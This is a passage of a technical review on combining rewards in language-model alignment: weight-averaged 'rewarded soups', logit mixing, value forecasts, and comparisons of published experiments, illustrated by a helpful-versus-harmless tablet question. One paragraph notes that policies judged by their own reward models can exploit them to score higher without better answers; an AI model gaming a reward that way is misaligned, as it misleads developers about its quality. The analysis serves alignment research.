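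The method relies on the KL penalty. With β = 0, the helpful copy would always give the full answer and the harmless copy would always refuse, whether the careful answer scored (7, 7) or (4, 4), so nobody could tell from the copies alone whether to prefer the careful answer. With β = 2, the helpful copy gives the well-made careful answer 27% of the time and would give the clumsy one only 7% of the time, so its probabilities reflect the score. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove more generally that if a penalty lets probabilities fall to exactly zero, no way of combining the trained policies is guaranteed to come within any fixed distance of the best one. The KL penalty avoids this problem because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.

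The copies must also share the same β. If the harmless copy had twice the β of the helpful one, its probabilities would reflect harmlessness only half as strongly, and weighting the two rewards equally would require an exponent of 1/3 on the helpful copy and 2/3 on the harmless one.

### From averaged weights to averaged logits

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total. Averaging two models' logits therefore has the same effect as taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1.

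If an answer were a single choice from a list, and the model's only parameters were one logit per option, a rewarded soup with λ = w would be exactly π_w, however far apart the models' logits were. Shi and colleagues point out a slightly more realistic case, in which training changes only a model's last linear layer. All the copies then feed that layer the same features, so averaging its weights averages the logits.

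In a real network, training changes earlier layers too, and averaging the weights only approximates averaging the outputs. Rame and colleagues show this in their Lemma 4. Let f(θ) be the model's output for some input, θ_λ the soup's parameters, and d the distance between the copies. For copies that are close together,

f(θ_k) = f(θ_λ) + ∇f(θ_λ)·(θ_k − θ_λ) + an error of order d²

Averaging this over the copies with coefficients λ makes the middle terms cancel, because θ_λ is itself the λ-weighted average of the θ_k. What remains is

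f(θ_λ) = Σ λ_k·f(θ_k) + an error of order d²

So when the copies are half as far apart, the error is about a quarter as large. The rewards follow the same approximation.

This explains why a soup of close copies still writes sensible text, but it can't show that the soup is near the optimum. The lemma applies equally to logits and probabilities, since for close copies the two kinds of average differ only by terms of order d². In the tablet example, the two averages differ a great deal (58% against 27% for the careful answer). On a single choice, averaging probabilities earns exactly the average of the copies' rewards, which is 5.5 on each criterion here, while the geometric mean earns 6.2. For close copies, any gain over the straight line between their rewards is therefore of the same order as the error the lemma ignores. Reinforcement learning moves weights only a short distance, but even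 that can produce very different answers.

Shi and colleagues also prove that averaging weights has no general guarantee under a KL penalty. They give a counterexample to the claim that, for every w, the best policy's parameters are some average of the copies' parameters. It has three possible answers and three rewards, where reward k gives 1 to answer k and 0 to the others. The starting model is uniform and β = 1. The network has two layers, and copy k has a single 1 in each layer, placed so that answer k gets a logit of 1.

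Averaging multiplies both of these entries by λ_k, and the network multiplies the layers together, so the soup's logits are λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3². For w = (0, 1/3, 2/3), the best policy needs logits of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t, since adding a constant to every logit changes nothing. The coefficients would then have to add up to

√t + √(t + 1/3) + √(t + 2/3)

which is at least 1.39, but coefficients must add up to 1. No soup gives the best policy. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) later restates the theorem with the same counterexample.

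In this example, the soup with λ = w falls only about 0.005 short of the objective's best value of 0.37. Shi and colleagues also chose the parameters by hand instead of training the copies from one starting model. If all three copies had the same first layer, with a 1 in every position, averaging the same three policies would cause no loss. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that soups usually fail.

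In another of their examples, an attention layer compares words using the product of two matrices. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, so a model and its sign-reversed copy behave identically, but averaging their weights sets both matrices to zero. Copies of one pretrained model are unlikely to end up with opposite signs like this.

### What goes wrong one token at a time

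Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding (MOD) runs all the copies side by side, averages their next-token logits with weights w instead of averaging their parameters, and picks the most likely token. This removes the approximation in Lemma 4, but it needs more memory than a soup because every copy or its adapter has to be loaded. MOD also takes the geometric mean at each token, which gives a different policy from π_w, the geometric mean over complete answers.

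An example with two-token responses shows this. Suppose β = 0.2, both rewards have equal weight, and every token has equal probability under the starting model. The first token is a or b. After a, one second token gets rewards of (1, 0) and the other gets (0, 1). After b, both second tokens get (0.6, 0.6).

The copy trained on the first reward likes a, because it can follow it with the token that earns a full point. Its probability of choosing a is

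(½·e^(1/0.2) + ½·e^0) / (½·e^(1/0.2) + ½·e^0 + e^(0.6/0.2)) = 74.7 / (74.7 + 20.1) = 0.79

The other copy also chooses a with probability 0.79, but follows it with the other token. Averaging their logits leaves the probability of a at 0.79. After a, the copies disagree completely, so the averaged policy chooses each second token with probability 0.5. Its expected score is 0.79·0.5 + 0.21·0.6 = 0.52 on each reward.

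A policy trained on the averaged reward would see 0.5 after a, whichever token comes next, and 0.6 after b. It would choose a with probability

e^(0.5/0.2) / (e^(0.5/0.2) + e^(0.6/0.2)) = 0.38

and earn 0.56 on each reward. The geometric mean over complete answers gives the same policy.

| Answers | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Logits averaged at each token | Geometric mean of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
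| a, earning (1, 0) | 78.3% | 0.5% | 39.4% | 18.9% |
| a, earning (0, 1) | 0.5% | 78.3% | 39.4% | 18.9% |
| b, earning (0.6, 0.6) | 21.2% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 62.2% |

The two calculations rescale at different times. After a, the copies assign very different probabilities to the two possible second tokens, so the geometric means of those probabilities add up to only 2·√(0.9933·0.0067) = 0.16 before rescaling. After b, the copies agree, so the total is 1. The mean over complete answers multiplies each first token's probability by this total, giving 0.79·0.16 = 0.13 for a and 0.21·1 = 0.21 for b, or 38% and 62% after rescaling. Mixing token by token rescales the second token's probabilities to add up to 100% after either first token, so these totals never affect the choice of first token.

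The untrained starting model earns 0.55 on each reward, so the even mix of two perfectly trained copies, at 0.52, is slightly worse than no training. Changing λ doesn't help, because both copies choose a with the same probability, and so does every mixture of them. Checking for linear mode connectivity doesn't reveal the problem either. The copies score (0.91, 0.13) and (0.13, 0.91), and the even mix scores exactly their average, which is all that the property requires. The second hypothesis behind soups fails, since the policy that scores 0.56 on both rewards beats the even mix on each.

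A weaker KL penalty makes the error larger. At β = 1, the averaged policy chooses *a* about 50% of the time, and the best policy chooses it about 48% of the time. At β = 0.05, the figures are 99.9% and 12%. A strong penalty keeps the copies close to the starting model, which limits how incompatible their strategies can become.

Something similar could happen with the tablet question. Both copies would make an opening such as "Here is what you should do" likely, since the helpful one can follow it with a dose and the harmless one can follow it with nothing but "see a doctor". Their average then has to continue an answer that the two copies would continue differently.

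Shi and colleagues prove a guarantee for MOD, but it applies to complete answers. The answer with the highest geometric mean is the most likely under the starting model among all answers whose weighted reward is at least as high as its own. Any answer that was more likely under the starting model and at least as well rewarded would have a higher geometric mean. The user doesn't choose this reward threshold. In the two-token example, the answer with the highest geometric mean begins with b, but picking the most likely token at each step gives an answer that begins with a.

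The paper describes a partial remedy called beam search, which keeps several unfinished answers and compares their products as they grow. Keeping two would be enough here, since both a and b survive the first step and the answers that start with b have the higher products at the second. A long answer has far more possible beginnings than a beam can hold, and the main PPO experiments used a beam of one. Shi and colleagues say that greedy search reduces performance only slightly, but they also list token-by-token decoding among the method's limitations.

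### Why separately trained values make the same mistake

Adding the forecasts of separately trained value models can overrate an opening, as with the one that seemed worth 8.3 when every answer after it scored 5. This is the same mistake as averaging logits at each token, and it always goes in the same direction. For an unfinished text s, the forecast for a policy ideally steered towards reward k alone is, as before,

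V_k(s) = β · log( average of exp(R_k/β) )

where the average is over the starting model's continuations of s. The correct forecast for the weighted reward, V_w, has the same formula with Σ w_k·R_k in place of R_k.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, relates them. For positive quantities X_k and weights that add up to one, the average of X_1^w_1 · … · X_N^w_N is at most (average of X_1)^w_1 · … · (average of X_N)^w_N. Setting X_k = exp(R_k/β), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

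V_w(s) ≤ Σ w_k·V_k(s)

The two sides are equal if the rewards with non-zero weight differ only by a constant across the continuations. Otherwise the sum is too high. The excess is larger for tokens that leave the criteria in conflict, so choosing tokens by the sum favours openings that postpone the conflict. An equal excess for every token would not change the choice, because only differences between tokens affect it.

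| First token | Forecast for reward 1 alone | Forecast for reward 2 alone | Weighted sum | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Steering the starting model by the weighted sum chooses a with probability 0.79, the same as averaging the copies' logits. The match holds in general because an ideal copy's next-token probabilities are proportional to P_start(token)·exp(V_k(s + token)/β), so multiplying the copies' probabilities adds their forecasts in the exponent.

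MAVIS makes this substitution. Carleton and colleagues derive the geometric mean over complete answers. Sampling from it would require a score for every possible answer, so they add up the separate forecasts instead. Their proof of improvement covers only a single reward, so it doesn't justify adding the forecasts.

The values in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) forecast what the starting model would do if left alone, and the method then chooses each step to protect the objective that is doing worst. Such values add up correctly, but they are too low for a policy that will go on being steered, as in the pharmacist example:

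Σ w_k · (average of R_k) ≤ V_w(s) ≤ Σ w_k·V_k(s)

In the two-token example, the left-hand side is exact (0.5 for a and 0.6 for b) because every continuation of a given opening has the same weighted reward. MAVIS starts from the lower sum, and each round of training moves it towards the upper one. More rounds improve each value model for its own reward but can make the combination worse where the rewards conflict. Since Carleton and colleagues train for only a few rounds, the error may be smaller in practice than the inequality allows.

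A multi-head critic used during training avoids the error because all its heads forecast rewards for the one policy being trained. Their weighted sum therefore equals the forecast for the weighted reward, as in the advantage identity. In the two-token example, both heads start with forecasts of 0.5 after a and 0.6 after b. Training shifts probability from a to b until the KL penalty for a further shift, 0.2·log(0.62/0.38), equals the 0.1 difference in reward, which happens when a has probability 0.38, the optimum. A critic that receives w as an input also avoids the error, provided all its heads forecast for the same w.

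### Imperfect copies and other ways to merge

So far the copies have been perfect. Shi and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect ones. Let L be the largest error in any answer's log-probability under any copy, and let C be a limit on how far the starting model diverges from each copy and from that copy's ideal version. Then

KL(mixture of the actual copies ‖ best policy) ≤ 2·e^C·L

With C = 1 and L = 0.1, the bound is 0.54. It becomes much looser for long answers, because an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to L = 2 over 200 tokens. L also covers answers that a copy almost never gives, which are sampled too rarely during training for their probabilities to be accurate. Yet these probabilities help determine which answers the mixture favors as a compromise between the two copies. The bound applies to mixtures of complete answers, so token-by-token mixing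 adds further error.

Later work extends the geometric mean to users who don't have a fixed w. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, consider a policy that should do as well as possible on whichever criterion comes out worst. They first subtract β·log(average of exp(R_k/β)) from each reward for every prompt, so that a reward whose scores are always low doesn't automatically count as the worst. The best policy is again a geometric mean of the copies over complete answers, but now the exponents λ come from the copies themselves. The right exponents minimise, on average over prompts, the logarithm of

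Σ_y π_1(y)^λ_1 · … · π_N(y)^λ_N

This sum measures how much the copies overlap across complete answers. In the two-token example, its minimum is 0.34, at equal exponents. Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate the exponents from answers sampled from the starting model, without further reinforcement learning. But applying the resulting mixture one token at a time still doesn't account for how much the copies overlap on later tokens.

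*Merge and Guide* (2025) proposes averaging "backbone" models that are each trained on a mixture of rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, rather than on a single reward. In the paper's worked example with two parameters, averaging the backbones comes much closer to the best solution for the user's reward weights than averaging the single-reward models does.

The same change nearly fixes the two-token example. A copy trained on a 60–40 mixture has a forecast of 0.52 after a, because the better of the two endings is now worth only 0.6 under that mixture. This copy and the average of the 60–40 and 40–60 copies both choose a with probability 0.41, compared with 0.38 for the best policy. Rame and colleagues saw a similar benefit on image captions when they added a scalarised model to the soup. However, averaging these two copies covers a narrower range of preferences and would give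 little control to a user who wants 90% of the weight on one reward. Covering the wider range requires more backbones, which brings the method closer to the grid of scalarised runs that soups were meant to replace.

An actual scalarised run won't reach π_w exactly either. It can stop early, settle on a poor solution or end up with parameters that depend partly on chance. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging weights also smooths out some of this random variation, as it does when researchers average several models trained for the same goal. They think this may be why their soups sometimes scored higher than scalarised training, even though no soup could beat a perfect scalarised run on the objective that run was trained for.

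## What side-by-side experiments found

Real scalarised runs are imperfect, and in most published comparisons they finish behind at least one of the methods meant to replace them.

### MOC against soups and scalarised runs

He and colleagues compared their MOC policy, which takes preference weights in the prompt, with rewarded soups, scalarised training and Rewards-in-Context. All four methods started from Llama-2-7B. They used 11 settings of w for three methods but only five for scalarised training. Higher values in the table are better, and the last column gives the average distance between a method's trade-offs, measured in reward.

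| Method | Settings of w | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Average hypervolume | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 14.176 | 10.220 | 12.198 | 1.520 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 6.692 | 9.257 | 7.974 | 1.312 |
| Scalarised training | 5 | 6.769 | 9.047 | 7.908 | 1.084 |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 6.100 | 8.905 | 7.502 | 1.010 |

MOC's average hypervolume is 54% higher than that of scalarised training. The soups are only 5% below scalarised training, which supports Rame and colleagues' claim that a few runs can nearly replace a whole series. The soups' trade-offs also follow the requested order almost exactly, with rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.96.

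The averages combine very different results for the two pairs of rewards. On humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume is more than double that of scalarised training, while the soups' is 10% lower than scalarised training's. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's is 13% higher than scalarised training's and the soups' is 2% lower.

The unequal number of settings also affects the comparison. Suppose two methods had the same front, a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Measured from (0, 0), the five points at He and colleagues' weights (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) would have a hypervolume of 0.37, while 11 evenly spaced points would have 0.45 because the gaps between them are smaller. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) shrinks the difference to 2%. The mean distance has the opposite bias, at 0.68 for the five points and 0.57 for the 11. So the soups are probably more than 5% behind scalarised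 training in quality, but they may offer at least as wide a range of trade-offs.

MOC's lead is harder to explain, since a scalarised run for each w should be able to match it. The scalarised runs may have stopped well short of their best, or MOC may have learned faster because training on one w helped with the others. MOC could also have moved further from the starting model, which usually raises both the reward and the KL penalty. He et al. ran all the rival methods themselves, and their tables compare rewards but not distance from the starting model.

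In another test by He and colleagues, which combined harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, MOC reached a hypervolume of 50.3, against 27.6 for Rewards-in-Context. They also compared MOC with MODPO, a version of DPO for several rewards. MOC scored 10.2 and MODPO 3.7, but this result is less informative because they trained MODPO only at equal weights, and so compared one policy with a whole front.

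### Lenient consensus against soups

Tan and colleagues tested Pareto-Lenient Consensus, their multi-head method with softened penalties, by training Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness and harmlessness, weighted equally. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers to 500 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper seems to have swapped the labels of the two single-reward models, so the table identifies them by their reward scores. GAPO is another method that trains one policy on several rewards, using the shortest combination of their gradients.

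| Method | Judge: helpful | Judge: harmless | Reward: helpful | Reward: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| Rewarded soup | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

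The judge's average was 7.49 for Pareto-Lenient Consensus and 6.18 for the soup. Linear mode connectivity requires a soup only to match the mean of the two models it averages, and this soup did not. Its helpfulness reward, printed as −0.68, is even lower than that of the model trained on harmlessness alone. The minus sign may be a misprint, because the paper gives the average of the soup's two rewards as 0.29, which fits +0.68. But +0.68 would still be below 0.78, the mean of the two single-reward models. With a one-billion-parameter model, the soup's helpfulness reward was −1.20, again below both single-reward models, and the printed average is consistent with that value.

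Soups did worse here than in any of the 2023 language experiments, where the rewards conflicted less. But the experiment isn't a clean test of multi-head critics, because the closest it came to a scalarised run was a version of the method without the softened penalties. The paper shows only training curves for that version, and they levelled off at lower rewards. The model trained on helpfulness alone also averaged 7.13 with the judge, higher than every method that combined the rewards except Pareto-Lenient Consensus.

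Tan and colleagues also traced fronts with six settings of w. On BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers about safety, their method's hypervolume was 31.7% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context, and its trade-offs were spread more than twice as widely. But the method is sensitive to the temperature that controls how much it softens the penalties. The sum of the humour and helpfulness rewards varied between 1.66 and about 2.7 across five temperatures from 0.01 to 5, without a steady trend, so luck or careful tuning could account for part of the method's lead.

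### Merging models or mixing data

Jang, Kim and colleagues proposed *Personalized Soups* in 2023, the same year as rewarded soups. They described users' wishes as choices between opposites, such as a concise answer or a detailed one. They trained a policy for each option and averaged the policies that matched a user's choices. Three such choices need six policies to cover eight combinations, and ten would need 20 policies to cover 1,024. The merged policies did about as well as policies trained for a particular combination.

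Developers who have examples of good behaviour can combine criteria without merging models or using reward models, by training one model on a pool of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of each kind of example then replaces w, and changing it requires a new training run, as in scalarised training.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares data mixing with model merging and says it is the first systematic benchmark of the two. It favours merging, but with a new method, RESM, instead of plain averaging. RESM gives special weight to outlying parameter changes and adapts to how sparsely training changed each layer. It is partly meant to stop noise in the preference data from building up as models are merged. The need for these corrections is consistent with the mixed results of plain averaging elsewhere.

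### Soups made from scalarised runs

Rame and colleagues added one scalarised model to a soup, whereas *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains every ingredient on a mixture of rewards. With two rewards, the first model trains on β_mix·R_1 + (1 − β_mix)·R_2, where β_mix is between 0.5 and 1, and the second trains with the two weights swapped.

To serve a user with weights w, they choose λ so that the λ-weighted sum of the ingredients' reward mixtures equals w. For β_mix = 0.8 and w = (0.7, 0.3), this gives λ = (0.83, 0.17), since 0.83·0.8 + 0.17·0.2 = 0.7. A user who cares only about the first reward gets λ = (1.33, −0.33). The negative coefficient puts the result on the line through the two models but past the first one, so it is no longer an average. This extends the range of trade-offs beyond the mixtures used in training, but neither of the hypotheses behind rewarded soups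 implies that these extrapolated models will work.

The results depend on the coefficients. When Xie and colleagues set λ = w, averaging models trained on mixed rewards did worse than an ordinary soup on one of three trade-offs and only slightly better on the other two.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B with 11 settings of w and compared the method with others, including MOD, which averages the models' logits at each token. The table gives hypervolumes (higher is better).

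| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Bone Soup | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

Rewarded soups and MOD perform almost equally well, although MOD avoids the error from averaging parameters instead of outputs. That error therefore seems to have little effect here. Changing the models being combined helped much more, as the two-token example would suggest.

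Some of the gain may come from a step after merging, in which Xie and colleagues push the model further away from the starting model by a fraction they tune on validation data. A developer could do the same with any soup. Their method also requires more training, because they try three values of β_mix for a fifth of the training steps each, which adds about 1.2 full runs for two rewards.

Xie and colleagues compared soups with scalarised training on T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, using the relevance, factuality and completeness rewards of Wu and colleagues. For pairs of rewards, the hypervolumes seem to favour even ordinary soups, with 0.82 against 0.61 for completeness and relevance. But the scalarised front had only three points for that pair and two for each of the others, while the soups' fronts had 10 or 11. With all three rewards together, the scalarised front dominated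 that of the ordinary soups, and the Bone Soup front dominated both.

### Merging during training

A second hybrid merges the copies repeatedly while they train. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, call it IterativeRS:

1. Make one copy of the model per reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward for m steps.
3. Average the copies, and use the result as the new starting point for all of them.
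4. Repeat until T steps are done, then average once more.

If m = T, the copies merge only at the end and the result is a rewarded soup. If m = 1, every copy takes one step from the same parameters ρ. Write J_i for the RLHF objective with reward i, and η for the step size. With λ = w, the average after the step is

Σ w_i·(ρ + η·∇J_i(ρ)) = ρ + η·∇(Σ w_i·J_i)(ρ)

which is a step of scalarised training. Choosing m therefore moves the method anywhere between the two.

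Ghari and colleagues bound how far the result can fall short of the best policy. They assume that each loss is shaped like a bowl, with curvature between μ and L, and that no gradient is larger than G. With equal weights and every copy training in each round, the shortfall is at most

[ (4L/μ²)·(3L·Δ + 4·(m − 1)²·G²) + (γL/2)·‖θ_start − θ*‖² ] / (γ + T)

Here θ* is the best set of parameters, and Δ measures how much is lost because a single policy has to serve all the rewards. The number γ depends on the curvatures and increases with m once m is large. The (m − 1)² term is the error added when the copies drift apart. For a fixed m, the bound shrinks towards zero as training continues. For a soup, where m = T, the bound grows with longer training and provides no guarantee. A larger γ also reduces the Δ term, so the researchers argue that a moderate m may work best. The losses of real language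 models are not bowl-shaped, so whether a moderate m works best for them has to be tested by experiment.

Each of the three tests used three equally weighted rewards, so each method had to produce only one trade-off. The first two used small GPT-2 models to design molecules and DNA sequences, and the third used Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives average scores.

| Task | Scalarised training | Rewarded soup | Rewards-in-Context | IterativeRS |
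|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 0.677 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.593 |
| Summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.452 | 0.485 |

The soups match scalarised training on the first two tasks and beat it on summaries. For summaries, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of λ for each merging method and kept the model with the highest average reward. They made no such selection for scalarised training, which may explain some of the difference. The molecule and DNA scores cover only outputs that no other output of the same model beat on every reward.

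IterativeRS had the highest average reward on all three tasks, with 25 rounds of merging for molecules and DNA and four for summaries. It is also meant to balance the rewards better. It did so for summaries, but for molecules it balanced them the worst of the four methods.

This approach loses much of what made soups attractive. The copies have to train in step, so separate teams can't work independently. Developers also have to choose w before training, because every merge uses it. They can still change λ at the final merge, but this makes less difference because the copies have had only m steps to grow apart since the previous merge.

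### Why the studies disagree

All four groups ran both Rewards-in-Context and rewarded soups. He and colleagues found Rewards-in-Context ahead on both pairs of rewards, and Tan and colleagues' judge also preferred it. Ghari and colleagues found it ahead on DNA and behind on the other two tasks. Xie and colleagues found it far behind on helpfulness and harmlessness, with less than half the soups' hypervolume, though He and colleagues had used the same base model and the same pair of criteria. A method's ranking evidently depends a good deal on who sets it up. Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to tune it, so a third party's comparison of two rival methods deserves more trust than researchers' report that their own new method won.

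The size of a win in hypervolume is hard to interpret because it depends on the reference point. Suppose one method produces a single policy at (1, 1) and another produces one at (2, 2). Their hypervolumes are 1 and 4 when measured from (0, 0), so the second method appears four times as good. They are 16 and 25 when measured from (−3, −3), a lead of 56%. Tan and colleagues use the worst scores seen in any of their experiments as the reference point, so adding one very bad method to the study would shrink every percentage lead.

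The choice of reference point may also have affected MOC's results. For humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume is 112% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context in the main comparison, but only 2% to 21% higher in the tests on new weights, which use a reference point of (−3, −3). For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lead grows from 10% to between 35% and 60%. He and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures because the new weights don't cover the whole front. But covering less of the front should lower the hypervolume, and MOC's hypervolumes are higher in the second set, so something else probably changed too.

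More seriously, most of these studies judge a policy by the reward models that trained it, so a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model scores higher without giving better answers. Two measures of the same criterion can also give very different results. Tan and colleagues' two single-reward models differ by 2.35 points on the harmlessness reward, more than one and a half times the usual spread between answers, but by only 0.24 on their second judge's ten-point scale. Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge for one pair of rewards, and it preferred Bone Soups to ordinary soups.

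Human evaluation is rare. Xie and colleagues list its absence as a limitation, and He and colleagues concede that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. In one sample from MOC, the prompt asks which fruits are good for someone with low potassium, and the policy suggests bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes. The paper's commentary rates this above a rival answer that only recommends seeing a doctor, but apples, grapes and berries are standard advice for people who need to avoid potassium. A dietitian would have caught this error, which a reward model built on GPT-2 would probably miss.

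The policies are also small: none of the language models in these four studies has more than eight billion parameters. If averaging works better in larger networks, as earlier work suggests, the results may understate how well it would work in commercial models. But larger models may also follow reward weights in a prompt more reliably, which would help the methods that use such prompts instead of averaging.

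### What developers do with specialist models

Technical reports from companies cover larger models, but they describe what a company did without comparing alternatives side by side. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from 2025, Google used several rewards in one stage of reinforcement learning, including learned reward models, tests that run the code the model writes, and checks of mathematical answers. Google also drew on methods that average the weights of several reward models to get a more reliable one, or of several policies trained towards the same goal. Neither kind of averaging combines policies trained for different goals, such as a helpful policy and a harmless one.

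Cohere's Command A, also from 2025, is closer to a rewarded soup. Cohere trained specialist models in areas such as code, safety and multilingual text, merged their weights, and then trained the merged model on human preferences. This last stage can recover some of the performance lost in merging, much as each new round does in IterativeRS. The specialists had different training data as well as different goals, so Command A's success is weak evidence about merging copies of a model that differ only in their reward.

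More recent models use specialists as teachers. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained a specialist for each domain and then had a single student write its own answers. At each token, the student learns from

log( P_teacher(token) / P_student(token) )

which is positive when the teacher for that kind of prompt finds the token more likely than the student does. The recipe that Lambert describes for Kimi K3 is similar. The student never has to average parameters, so the specialists can move as far from the starting model as they like. It also gets a signal on every token without needing a critic.

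This works well when each prompt can be assigned to one teacher, as with a mathematics problem or a coding task, but helpfulness and harmlessness often apply to the same prompt. On the question about a neighbour's tablets, a teacher trained for helpfulness would favour giving a dose and one trained for harmlessness would favour refusing, so the developer would still have to decide how much each should count.

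## Conflicting criteria and faulty reward models

Averaging weights works best when the rewards agree, which is also when developers least need to balance them. Rame and colleagues concede much of this in their appendices. Their averaged models gained most over scalarised training when the rewards were similar, and compared less well when one reward conflicted with the others.

### Soups of opposed rewards

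The clearest cases come from image captioning, where the rewards were standard measures of overlap with human captions. BLEU-4 and ROUGE give high scores to similar captions, and for this pair the Pareto front from averaging weights lay well above that from training on a weighted sum of the rewards. Training on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, lowered the other scores, and when METEOR was one of the two rewards, training on the weighted sum did better than averaging weights.

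Image generation followed the same pattern. With two similar reward models of aesthetic taste, a weighted average containing 10% or 20% of the second copy scored higher than the first copy alone, even on the first copy's own reward. Rame and colleagues then added a third reward for images that a filter classifies as safe for work. Poor images triggered the filter less often, so this reward conflicted with image quality, and scalarised training scored higher than the soup.

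They give two possible explanations. Copies trained on opposed rewards may move further apart, so that the straight line between their weights no longer passes through good models. Opposed rewards may also have a larger curvature ratio M, which loosens the bound on how much reward a soup loses. The second explanation is weaker, because a looser bound allows a larger loss but doesn't show that the soup does worse.

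A soup may handle exactly opposed rewards more easily than partly conflicting ones. If one reward is the negative of the other, their equally weighted sum is constant, and the KL penalty makes the starting model the best policy. The two copies begin training in opposite directions, so their average should also be close to the starting model. The tablet question is harder because a good compromise exists, but neither copy gives it often.

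When rewards conflict, Rame and colleagues suggest first training one model on all of them, then making the specialised copies from that model. This reintroduces joint training, which can also fail when criteria conflict.

### When joint training sacrifices a criterion

Scalarised training can raise the weighted sum while one of the rewards falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. In their main test, they trained language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards: a correct answer, a clear step-by-step layout, and an answer shorter than the average so far in training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on correctness alone answered 53.5% of problems correctly. With all three rewards, it answered 35.9% correctly, although nearly every answer was clear and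 the average length was 113 tokens instead of 505.

Their explanation starts with one small training step. The ideal step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η·s), where s is the weighted score and η the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. The average of reward m then changes by approximately

η · Cov(r_m, s)

The covariance is the average of r_m·s minus the product of the averages of r_m and s. Lu and Jiang compute it over the answers the policy currently gives to a prompt, then average it over prompts. A reward rises if answers with high total scores tend to do well on that reward, and falls if they tend to do badly.

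Suppose a policy writes four answers to the tablet question and three reward models each give 0 or 1.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Short | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with a dose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Long, careful answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| First refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The average score is 0.583 and half of the answers are helpful. Helpfulness times the score averages (0.33 + 0.67)/4 = 0.25, so the covariance between helpfulness and the score is 0.25 − 0.5·0.583 = −0.042. The same calculation gives +0.063 for harmlessness and +0.042 for brevity. With η = 1, the exact step lowers helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.46 and raises harmlessness and brevity.

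For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part per reward:

Cov(r_m, s) = Σ_j w_j · Cov(r_m, r_j)

In the example, helpfulness has a covariance of +0.25 with itself, −0.125 with harmlessness and −0.25 with brevity. If the other two rewards share the remaining weight equally, the step reduces helpfulness unless helpfulness gets more than 43% of the weight.

Small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, and the answer that is worse on one reward has a total score 0.1 higher. At η = 1, each step adds 0.1 to that answer's log-odds. Its probability rises from 10% to 50% in about 22 steps and reaches 90% after another 22.

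Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining rewards and one of their own on three small models. Of the 30 runs on mathematics problems, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. All but one of these 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. The larger Ministral-8B also lost accuracy, falling from 74% to 51%, while Qwen3-8B rose from 31% to 80% under the same training. On a summarisation task, one model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content.

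The usual test for conflict, which compares the rewards' update directions, would have missed the problem because those directions rarely opposed each other. The covariance law doesn't fully explain it either. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total score was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts. Steps that each improve accuracy can't add up to a decline. However, the law assumes an ideal step for each prompt, whereas real prompts share the network's parameters and the researchers measured accuracy on other problems.

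Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also stall at solutions that favour easy rewards, especially if the model rarely produces the best answer to begin with, but they can't calculate the quantities in this theory for a real language model. The brevity reward may be another cause. It compares each answer with the average length so far, so the standard gets stricter as answers get shorter. A policy trained on brevity alone ended up writing two-token answers. Liu and colleagues used a fixed 4,000-token limit for GDPO, which doesn't tighten as answers get shorter, and accuracy fell much less in their tests.

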